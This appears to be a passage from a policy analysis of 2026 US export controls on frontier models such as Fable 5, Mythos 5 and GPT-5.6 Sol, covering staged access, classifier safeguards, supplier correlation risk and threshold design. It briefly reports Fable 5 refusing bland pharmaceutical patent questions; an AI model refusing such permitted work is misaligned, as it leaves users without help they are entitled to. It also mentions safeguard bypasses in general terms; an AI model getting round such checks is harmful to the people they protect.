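However, officials published no measurable threshold that either company had exceeded. The federal test for a "covered frontier model" was still two months from completion. Sol was also below the Critical threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own.

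Any unstated standard is hard to infer from the decisions. If officials meant to restrict every model that could find the flaws Amazon reported, they should also have restricted GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models. A more coherent standard would be to restrict models with Mythos-level ability whose safeguards someone had bypassed. That would explain why Fable went offline while weaker models stayed available, and why it returned once Anthropic could block the bypass technique. But it doesn't explain the treatment of Sol, for which nobody had reported a similar bypass.

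The restrictions therefore spread because OpenAI had a similar model ready for release the same month, when officials were already alarmed. Neither company is known to have crossed a common threshold. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company, which gives its rivals another reason to want a published standard.

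According to Mayer Brown, the department could have set a threshold by adding a temporary category to its list of controlled items, with technical parameters for the models of concern. Every developer could then have compared its model with the parameters. Their exposure might have become more closely correlated, but it would also have been easier to foresee.

### Staged access since June

Staged access means releasing a model to approved users first and to the public later, if at all. Developers adopted it before the government intervened and have continued it since the June controls ended.

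| Model | First users | Public access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos preview, April 2026 | Selected organisations | None in this form | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Public for Fable, vetted partners for Mythos | Fable only | Anthropic |
| The same models, 12 June to 1 July | Nobody, then approved American organisations for Mythos | None | Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | About 20 approved partners | From 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request |
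| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Public for Fable, approved organisations for Mythos | Fable only | Anthropic |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Both are again the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cyber security and biology, while organisations that work in cyber security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. In June, Mythos was for defenders of computer systems. Adding biomedical researchers lets a second group of specialists do work that the public version may block.

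### How safeguards can turn a cliff into a slope

Safeguards let a developer restrict particular uses of a model instead of the whole model. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. They block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws in a program. They also block some probably innocent requests, a practice Anthropic calls a safety margin. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers it instead, and the user keeps Fable 5 for other requests.

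Suppose that out of every 1,000 requests, 5 are harmful, 15 are ambiguous and 40 fall in the safety margin. The developer blocks these 60, and users still get the stronger model for 94 per cent of requests. If the next version is better at hacking, the developer might double the margin to 80 requests, which would reduce access to 90 per cent. Access therefore declines gradually as the danger increases, whereas a rule that barred the public at a fixed level of ability would cut it from 100 per cent to zero.

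OpenAI built a similar system for Sol. Classifiers examine an answer as the model writes it and can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across an account, since a single question about a software flaw could come from an attacker or from someone trying to fix it.

Safeguards burden innocent users. The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable's return blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts routine programming more often. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and it admits that it has lost some goodwill over this policy.

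Safeguards can also expose a release to a new and sudden risk, which is that someone finds a way around them. Anthropic could offer Fable 5 to the public only because it believed the safeguards would hold, so a single report of a bypass three days after launch put the whole release in doubt, even though the model's abilities hadn't changed. Anthropic expects people to keep finding bypasses.

A severity scale would make it easier to match the response to the bypass. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a technique on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models gave the same results. A universal bypass, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour,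 would score much higher.

Developers of open-weight models can't restrict a release by degrees in the same way, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifiers. A developer worried about one dangerous ability has to train it out of the model or withhold the weights from everyone.

### Models and features delayed in the EU

Companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in the European Union, the best-known of them for reasons other than the AI Act's threshold.

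| Product | What happened | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Unavailable for about four weeks from the end of March 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | Postponed in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Withheld from EU developers from 2024 | Mainly privacy, according to Axios |
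| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Competition, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Launched in December 2024, reached the EU about 11 weeks later | OpenAI named none |

The privacy cases arose under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies use personal data regardless of the size of their models. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout the country. It restored the service after adding an age check, giving users more information and letting them object to the use of their data. This was a deployment cliff much like Fable's, since the model was the same before and after the order.

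Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies in Europe, prompted two of the other delays. It told Google that it hadn't received enough information about Bard, and it asked Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta postponed its assistant in response. A month later, Meta said it was withholding Llama models that could process images because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Axios reported that the company's difficulty was with the GDPR, not the AI Act.

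Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals, and argued that complying could weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, saw the decision as an admission that Apple's new features would limit competition. Limited language support also contributed to the delay, because Apple Intelligence did not support French, German, Italian or Spanish until the update that brought it to European iPhones.

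The Digital Markets Act and the GDPR each expose a different group of developers to shared regulatory risk than a compute threshold does. In 2024 the Digital Markets Act applied to Apple, Google and Meta because of the size of their platforms, but not to OpenAI or Anthropic. The GDPR can affect any developer that uses Europeans' data, including one whose models are far too small for the AI Act's upper tier.

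The AI Act can't have required any of the delays in the table, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Some companies may have been more cautious because they anticipated the Act, and Sora's delay remains unexplained. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of an American law.

### Duties to report and powers to hold a model back

A duty to report doesn't have to delay a release, because a developer can prepare the report while it finishes the model. Suppose California's transparency report takes three weeks to write. A developer that starts a month before launch loses no time. If it discovers only a week before launch that further training has taken its model over 10^26 operations, it has to postpone the launch by two weeks. The developer can end that delay by finishing the report.

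New York's disclosure statement is a partial exception. A large developer will have to file it before operating a frontier model in the state, but the small daily penalty for not filing is unlikely to stop a major launch.

When officials have the power to hold a model back, the developer no longer controls the schedule. Anthropic could train a new classifier as fast as its staff could work, but Fable 5 stayed offline until the Commerce Department lifted its controls. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model could have the same effect. Uncertainty makes the disruption worse, because customers can plan around a two-week delay much more easily than around a suspension with no end date.

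A report can also lead to a suspension. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, points out that the June order began with a competitor's private warning to a cabinet secretary. That competitor, Amazon, has a large stake in Anthropic's success, so sabotage is an unlikely motive. But if one report can shut down a product, companies may hesitate to tell officials about weaknesses in their own models and may be more willing to report weaknesses in their rivals' models.

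Review before release doesn't remove this risk. CEPA notes that the American and British governments had both examined Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic had given officials a chance to object, but the United States had no formal process for clearing a model, so CEPA's description of Fable 5 as cleared is too strong.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a compulsory 30-day review before release and a new agency with milder remedies for later problems, such as requiring a fix or narrowing access. He expects most of the review to overlap with the developer's own testing. Without any overlap, the review would have delayed Fable 5's release by 30 days, longer than the 19 days it was unavailable after its release, but customers would have known about the delay in advance and wouldn't have lost a model they had already started to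 use.

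## Customers who depend on several exposed developers

A company that relies on an AI model can lose access to it through a technical fault, a decision by the developer or a government order. A contract with a second developer protects the company well if the problem affects only the first, but much less if a single rule, or shared alarm among officials, makes both developers' models unavailable.

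### How much a second supplier helps

Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable with probability p on any given day. Let ρ be the correlation between their outages, which is 0 if the outages are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The probability that both suppliers are unavailable is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

To see why, suppose that on a share ρ of days a single event determines whether both suppliers work or both fail. On those days, both are out with probability p. On the remaining days, each fails independently with probability p, so both are out with probability p². The weighted average is ρp + (1 − ρ)p², which is the same formula rearranged.

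If p is 5 per cent, each supplier is unavailable for about 18 days a year. The table shows how often both would be unavailable to a customer at the same time.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both unavailable | Days a year with neither | Share of the main supplier's outages that the backup covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 4 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 10 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 15 | 19% |
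| 1 | 5% | 18 | 0% |

Adding a third supplier with the same exposure barely lowers a customer's chance of having no supplier. At ρ = 0.8, that chance falls from 4.05 per cent to just over 4 per cent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared event. If the outages were unrelated, a third supplier would cut the risk to a twentieth of what it is with two.

These numbers are illustrative. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in 2026, about 5 per cent of the year, but one outage is too little evidence to establish how often outages happen, let alone how closely two developers' outages correlate.

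The correlation, ρ, also depends on the cause of the failure, and is close to zero for faults that mostly affect one model. On 16 July 2026, a fault at a supplier raised error rates for Fable 5 in Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, for four and a half hours, and about 31 per cent of requests failed at the worst point. According to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), other models mostly worked normally, and users could avoid the problem by switching to one.

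Whether a backup from another developer protects a customer against government restrictions depends on how capable the backup is. After the June order against Anthropic, an administration official said that other companies' models posed no national security threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. A customer with a weaker backup therefore faced little risk of losing it under the same policy, while a customer with an equally strong backup risked restrictions on both models.

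Buying the same model through another cloud company does not protect customers from such an order. ActuIA reports that Amazon Web Services, which hosts Anthropic's models, confirmed that access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended for all users in all regions.

### Who lost access in June 2026

Customers took up Fable 5 quickly in the three days it was on sale before Anthropic withdrew it. Vercel runs a gateway that routes requests from companies' applications to many developers' models. In *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), Vercel counted 22 requests to Fable 5 for every 100 to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in its first days. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot on the day of the order and apologised to its users, who could still choose any other Claude model.

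Fable 5's short time on sale probably limited the damage. In *Total Recall*, Forrester, a firm that advises companies on technology, considers a substantial impact on businesses unlikely because most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products. It warns that the next suspension may come after customers have done so.

American and foreign customers lost Fable 5 for the same length of time, but foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos through Anthropic's Glasswing programme earlier in June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Some of them, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to an earlier preview version throughout (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). After the government lifted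 its controls on 30 June, Mythos 5 was still open only to approved American organisations.

Constantin writes that the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes negotiations that began in late May and continued for months, which suggests that ENISA had not yet started using the model. It eventually received Mythos 5 but not the newer version 5.1. The Next Web (2026) reports that European officials had discussed access with the White House. A customer's relationship with Anthropic was therefore no longer enough to restore the service. According to Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), politicians from Gabriel Attal in France to Geert Wilders in the Netherlands responded by calling for European control over AI.

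iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports security teams' complaint that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. A writer at the law firm Steptoe had seen Fable 5 balk at bland patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products, and found it "even touchier than before" after it returned.

### What customers switched to

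Developers who had been testing Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, according to The Next Web, which called the loss significant for programming-heavy work. A second supplier helped these customers because the government had not restricted GPT-5.5. Customers who wanted an equally strong replacement did worse, since OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also restricted during Fable 5's last days offline.

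Traffic data show some movement away from Anthropic, but it is unclear whether the order caused it. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unofficial study of the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6 per cent two weeks later. The share of the Chinese developer Z.ai rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. The study concludes that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost.

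That conclusion is too strong. Z.ai released a cheap new model, GLM-5.2, four days after the order and would have attracted customers anyway. About half of Anthropic's decline reversed its gain from Fable 5's launch, and its traffic fell by only 5 per cent in absolute terms. Chinese models were also already popular on OpenRouter, where Fortune (2026) reports that they held the top four places in the week of the order.

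Spending moved less than traffic. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65 per cent in May to 61 per cent in June, roughly its level in April, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3 to 16.1 per cent. Open-weight models accounted for 29 per cent of the text processed in June but under 4 per cent of spending, so customers were mostly using them for cheap, high-volume work. Cohere, a Canadian developer, described a surge of enquiries from companies and governments in BetaKit's *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models*, though those who enquire may not switch.

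None of these figures include the projects that customers postponed or the work that a weaker model did badly, so how much the suspension harmed customers is still unknown.

### What each fallback gives up

The best fallback depends on which restriction a customer expects. The table applies to a customer outside the United States that normally uses a leading American model.

| Fallback | Works after an order against one model? | After an order against one company? | After a restriction on all top-tier American models? | After a cut-off of American AI services abroad? |
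|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival American developer's best model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An older model from the same supplier | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A smaller model from another American developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open weights on the customer's own computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign developer's service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

**An older model from the same supplier** is the easiest to adopt because the contract, data terms and software connections stay the same, but it can be considerably less capable. According to Anthropic figures reported by the newsletter Claude Marketplaces, Fable 5 scored 80.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 per cent. A company that went back to Opus 4.8 would see about 31 failures per 100 such tasks instead of 20.

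For many customers the older model is already the normal choice. Willison cites July billing data from Ramp, which issues business payment cards, in which Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 per cent of spending on Anthropic's models, more than any other model. He attributes Fable's lower popularity to its price.

Automatically switching to the older model can also cause problems. For example, an agent that approves refunds may have passed its tests with one model but make costly mistakes with another.

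**A smaller model below the threshold** costs less and may be good enough for routine work. Steptoe notes that Harvey, a legal tool that combines several developers' models, most recently added the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5. Smaller models do worse on long, difficult tasks, and they are often easier to mislead with malicious instructions hidden in a document. They are legally safe only if officials restrict models by overall ability. Anthropic found that even its small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit behind the June order, so a rule against that behaviour could cover small models too.

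**Running open-weight models locally** gives the strongest protection against a suspension, because nobody else can switch off a copy on the customer's own machines. The customer also keeps its data in-house, but it has to buy or rent suitable chips, install its own safeguards and watch for misuse, which a developer would otherwise do.

Performance is better than the low prices suggest. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 found software flaws more accurately than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens (fragments of text) per task, against 16,000 for GPT-5.5, so customers save less per task than the difference in price per token suggests.

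Many customers who use open-weight models don't have this protection. Vercel's 29 per cent covers only models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serve themselves. These customers depend on a Chinese company's service, which the company or either government could interrupt. To protect themselves, they would have to download the weights and arrange somewhere else to run them before any interruption.

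Open-weight models may also depend on the American models they replace. The French government's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, argues in *Dependence Day?* that Chinese laboratories almost certainly closed much of their gap with American models by distilling them. If so, existing open-weight models would keep working during a long restriction on access to American models, but better ones could arrive more slowly.

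**A developer in another country** avoids an order addressed to American companies, but its models are usually less capable. Mistral, for instance, has no model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to public estimates. Forrester calls the urge to move to a foreign supplier "understandable and wrong" as a complete solution, because European and Chinese models are subject to their own governments and export rules, but it recommends foreign developers as a backup. The Logic reports that Mistral and Cohere both have a sizeable share of their staff and business in the United States, which gives the US government some influence over them.

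Most companies could sensibly combine a leading model for daily use, a weaker one from another developer for short interruptions, and downloaded open weights for the few tasks that can't stop. Each model has to pass the company's tests before an emergency. Keeping all three ready costs money, so a company that uses AI mainly to draft emails could reasonably skip the open weights.

### Duties that pass down to customers

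A rule addressed to a developer can create work for its customers. To keep serving Americans under the June order, Anthropic would have needed its customers to check their employees' nationality and prove that they had blocked the foreign ones. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need such controls. Forrester expects the checks to involve companies' legal, privacy and personnel departments as well as computer security.

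Some customers may instead get better access to models. Ropes & Gray warns that the choice of "trusted partners" under the federal order of 2 June could affect competition, since a chosen company could use a model for weeks before its rivals. The order also directs the federal cyber security agency to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to use covered models for cyber defence.

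Many companies depend on models they did not buy directly. A hospital might purchase scheduling software from one firm and transcription software from another without knowing that both run on Claude and so depend on the same developer. Forrester recommends asking software suppliers which models each product uses and whether they have tested a replacement. The answers would also reveal products built on different models that face the same restriction.

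In the EU, a customer that modifies a model can become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of one-third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trained with an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would be about 3.2 × 10^24. One Nvidia H100 chip, running at a typical 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take 2.2 million hours to reach it. At $2 an hour, the modification would cost about $4.5 million, far more than a hospital or a bank would normally spend on fine-tuning.

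The threshold is lower if the customer neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute. For a model in the Act's lower tier, the guidelines then set it at one-third of 10^23 operations, which a customer would reach after spending about $46,000, by the same arithmetic. A customer with a modest budget can therefore become a provider because the developer kept its compute secret.

For such a customer, the ordinary documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification, such as the new training data. If the original model is in the upper tier, the customer may have to meet that tier's duties too. When the Commission published the guidelines in 2025, it expected few modifications to reach the threshold. California's law is more lenient towards customers, because it covers a company only if the company itself has used more than 10^26 operations on a model.

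Legal duties can also delay a switch to a fallback model. The AI Act treats some applications, such as software that evaluates people's creditworthiness, as high-risk and requires an assessment before they go into service. If a bank replaced the underlying model in a way the original assessment hadn't anticipated, it might need a new assessment. It could avoid the delay by assessing the system with both models from the start.

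### When a whole sector loses access

Correlation can matter a great deal to a sector even when an individual company can hardly detect it. Suppose 100 banks each rely on one of five developers, with 20 banks per developer, and each developer is out 5 per cent of the time. On average, five banks lose service on any day, whatever the correlation. If the outages are independent, the chance that more than half the banks lose service on the same day is about 0.1 per cent. At ρ = 0.8, with the shared event affecting all five developers, that chance is about 4 per cent.

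Losing many firms at once is worse than losing the same number one by one, because firms normally cover for each other. *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), a Federal Reserve paper by Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft, examines a cyberattack that disabled a technology company for several days. The American banks it served had trouble sending payments, so other banks received less money than they expected and risked being unable to make their own payments. Those other banks borrowed or drew on reserves, which stopped the problem from spreading further. This worked because the other banks had working systems and spare cash.

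AI suppliers may have much less spare capacity. On Vercel's gateway in June, Anthropic handled 32 per cent of the text and OpenAI 10.3 per cent. If all of Anthropic's customers on the gateway had moved to OpenAI, OpenAI's load there would have quadrupled. One gateway doesn't represent the whole market, but OpenAI had to turn away new subscribers in September after an ordinary product launch. A backup contract that works when one bank needs it could fail if every bank switches suppliers at once.

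Firms can end up in this position even when each makes a sensible choice. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when several employers adopt the same hiring algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall because they lose the benefit of independent opinions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. Similarly, each bank that picks the most capable model increases the number of banks that one restriction would affect.

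Using different developers doesn't make the models' judgements independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A bank that switches suppliers in an emergency may therefore restore its service with a model that makes many of the same errors.

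Financial authorities have begun to treat dependence on AI suppliers as a risk to the financial system. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that an outage of one or several important models could leave many firms unable to provide services such as urgent payments. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the largest economies, suggested monitoring reliance on generative AI suppliers by tracking how critical a service is, how concentrated its suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them. It found that most authorities were still at an early stage of such monitoring.

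Some authorities can supervise important technology suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026 a committee of the British Parliament urged the Treasury to use similar powers over major AI and cloud companies. Such supervision can make a supplier improve its data centres and test its recovery plans, but it offers little protection against a government order, because even the most reliable supplier has to obey one.

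The danger of losing several models at once depends on what firms use them for. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, only 17 per cent of the AI applications in use relied on foundation models, and 2 per cent of all applications made decisions without human involvement. Losing every leading model for a week would then have been a nuisance for most firms. The risk is much greater if models approve payments or detect fraud, staff can no longer do the work by hand, and the permitted replacements haven't passed their tests. AI use has grown quickly since 2024, so the survey is a poor guide to how many firms now face that greater risk.

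Cyber defence may reach that point sooner than payments. *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (Balu, 2026) reports that Canada's banking regulator warned the largest institutions in July about Mythos and other advanced models. If officials restrict such models for fear of attacks, banks may lose their best tools for finding flaws just when they most need them, while attackers can still use open-weight models.

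## Ways to make thresholds less abrupt and less prone to error

A rule that binds every developer at once keeps careful companies from falling behind careless ones, but it also means that a regulator's mistake affects all of them. A badly designed test may hold back several harmless models together or let several dangerous ones through.

### One shared test or several

Suppose five developers each finish a harmless model, and the official test wrongly flags a harmless model 20 per cent of the time. If the models are so alike that the test gives all five the same result, officials have a 20 per cent chance of holding back all of them and an 80 per cent chance of holding back none. If five examiners with the same error rate each test one model, and their errors are unrelated, the chance of holding back all five falls to about 0.03 per cent, but the chance of holding back at least one rises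 to about 67 per cent.

| | One shared test | Five independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of harmless models on hold | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is on hold | 20% | 67% |
| Chance that all five are on hold | 20% | 0.03% |

Independent tests are much better for a customer who needs a replacement model, but a shared test is safer if a single release could cause a catastrophe. Suppose all five models are dangerous and each test misses the danger 20 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one dangerous model reaches the public is then 67 per cent with independent tests and 20 per cent with a shared one.

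Independent tests are also hard to arrange, because examiners tend to use the same benchmarks. If a flaw in a shared method determined all five results half the time, the chance of holding back all five harmless models would be about 10 per cent. Developers may also look for the most lenient examiner. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate examiners and assign the best ones to developers at random.

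Another option is to have more than one examiner test the same model. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, two examiners will disagree in 32 per cent of cases. Having a third examiner settle those cases lowers the error rate to about 10 per cent for both harmless and dangerous models.

The advocacy group ARI proposes something similar in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Government staff would examine every developer at first. If enough qualified private examiners emerged, two of them would eventually check each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. A marked disagreement between them would prompt a review. The government alone would still decide what counts as adequate safety, so a mistake in its standards would affect every developer no matter how many examiners applied them.

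### Duties that rise in steps

Regulators can make a threshold less abrupt by dividing its duties among several thresholds. Suppose the full set of duties costs $40 million and each doubling of compute is worth $20 million to a developer. With a single threshold T, a developer planning to use almost four times T would do better to stop at T, giving up nearly three-quarters of its planned compute. If regulators instead imposed $10 million of those duties at each of T, 2T, 4T and 8T, no developer would gain by giving up more than about 29 per cent of its planned compute.

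Steps create more thresholds for companies to stay just below, as the American bank rules did after 2019. They also give a growing company only temporary relief. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would go from T to 8T in about 16 months, which would give it time to hire compliance staff, but it would still face the heavier duties.

A ban on public release is harder to split into levels than paperwork requirements. Regulators can approximate a graduated ban by requiring stronger safeguards, such as Fable 5's classifiers, as a model's abilities grow. Fines can rise continuously. Anthropic proposes penalties that grow with a developer's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

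### Compute first, then capability tests

Officials can use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, then use the results to choose which developers have heavy duties. This reduces the number of harmless models that a rule burdens. Suppose 100 models exceed the threshold and ten of them are dangerous. A test that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags nine of the 90 harmless models would put 18 models under the heavy duties instead of 100.

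Compute suits this first stage because it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A high threshold also exempts small developers automatically, since only costly training runs exceed it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think measuring compute will get harder. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, people usually assumed that pre-training took about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. By 2025, industry observers thought later stages took 10 to 20 per cent. If future models keep learning after release, legislators will have to decide whether to count the compute that runs them. They may also have to decide how to treat a small model whose design came from a larger, covered one.

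The main weakness of a compute filter is that officials never test dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but was almost certainly too small to reach the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Lowering the threshold would catch more such models but give officials more models to test.

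Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that dropping the compute filter and regulating only models with known dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to investigate those abilities. A compute filter avoids this problem if every model above the threshold must be tested for them.

In September, Amodei suggested slowing progress at the frontier either by limiting compute for capabilities research or by blocking models that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei now prefers the capability threshold because it rewards developers for making models safer. A developer could then cross the threshold by improving its safeguards. But Parekh points out that Amodei also wants the government to be able to stop a training run, which would come close to requiring a licence to train. An error in the agency's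 test could then stop research as well as releases at several companies.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch AI projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030. A frontier-relative threshold moves with the largest or most capable existing model. For example, it might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Such a threshold should cover roughly the same number of new models each year, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

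The example below compares three designs. A smaller developer trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, slightly above a fixed threshold of 10^26, and the leading developer trains one with 2 × 10^27. The full duties are a published safety report, outside testing before release and a yearly audit.

| Design | Smaller developer | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 10^26 | Report, outside testing and audit | Report, outside testing and audit |
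| Report from 10^26, testing and audit from 10^27 | Report only | Report, outside testing and audit |
| All duties from a tenth of the largest run, now 2 × 10^26 | None | Report, outside testing and audit |

With the single threshold, the smaller developer can avoid every duty by cutting its compute by about 9 per cent. With steps, the same cut lets it avoid only the report. With the moving threshold, it could increase its compute by 80 per cent before any duty applied. If the leader's next run were five times larger, that threshold would rise to 10^27.

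If the outside test wrongly flagged both models, the single threshold would hold back both developers, while the other two designs would hold back only the leader. But if the smaller model were good at designing pathogens, only the single threshold would have required an outside test of it.

A threshold that rises with the largest training run works badly for dangers that don't depend on what rival models can do. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold rises tenfold in about 17 months. The duties would then no longer cover a new model as large as today's leader, even if it could help someone make a weapon. Regulators could keep a fixed threshold for the most dangerous abilities and use a moving one for general duties.

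Developers would also find it hard to tell whether a moving threshold covered them, because their rivals rarely disclose how much compute they use. A regulator that received confidential figures could announce the threshold once a year. Developers could then plan for it, although each year's increase would reveal something about the leading developer's training runs.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would hardly reduce correlated exposure among the five big American developers. They have such similar computing capacity that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would probably cover all of them all the time.

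Officials can also revise a fixed threshold by hand. CSIS notes that they might raise it if models trained with more than 10^26 operations go for months without serious incidents, or lower it to cover smaller models if training becomes more efficient. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers also be able to replace the measure itself. Deciding who may make these changes is difficult. An abandoned provision of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose catastrophic risks, but the legislature would have had to pass a new law to cover them. That procedure is slower than having the European Commission designate a model, but it limits the damage from one official's mistake.

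### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies based on how much they spend on AI, regardless of which models they build. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball co-wrote the proposal before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

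The paper compares AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. A drug changes much less after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A company-based rule can also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee.

Company-based rules make thresholds less abrupt at release because no single model triggers them. A developer would know from its budget that the rule covered it. It could report new capabilities at regular intervals and major decisions as it made them, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model counted as new. If reporting were the only duty, using slightly more training compute would not change a launch date.

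A company could try to stay under the spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already let officials treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American companies at the frontier. That seems right for the leading companies, but one spending $990 million a year would still have a reason to delay some purchases until January.

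Models that are cheap to train but dangerous are a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if developers well behind the frontier can build models that help people make biological weapons, and that they have no very good answer to this. A rule limited to the biggest spenders would also apply to all the leading developers at once, so it would make coverage easier to predict but would not reduce the damage from a bad standard.

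Several proposals combine a compute threshold with a financial one. Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. ARI's would set the thresholds at 10^26 operations and $100 million a year in training spending. Requiring both exempts small companies and rich ones that train only small models, but a developer can avoid the rule by staying below either the compute threshold or the financial one.

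### Phase-in periods

A phase-in period gives developers time to prepare for a new duty. Anthropic proposes that developers begin using outside evaluators within six months of a law's enactment. Six months may be too short to train enough evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature evaluation industry doesn't yet exist. Under ARI's plan, private examiners would start work only once officials certified that enough of them were qualified. This condition avoids forcing developers to use unqualified examiners, but it could delay the use of private examiners indefinitely.

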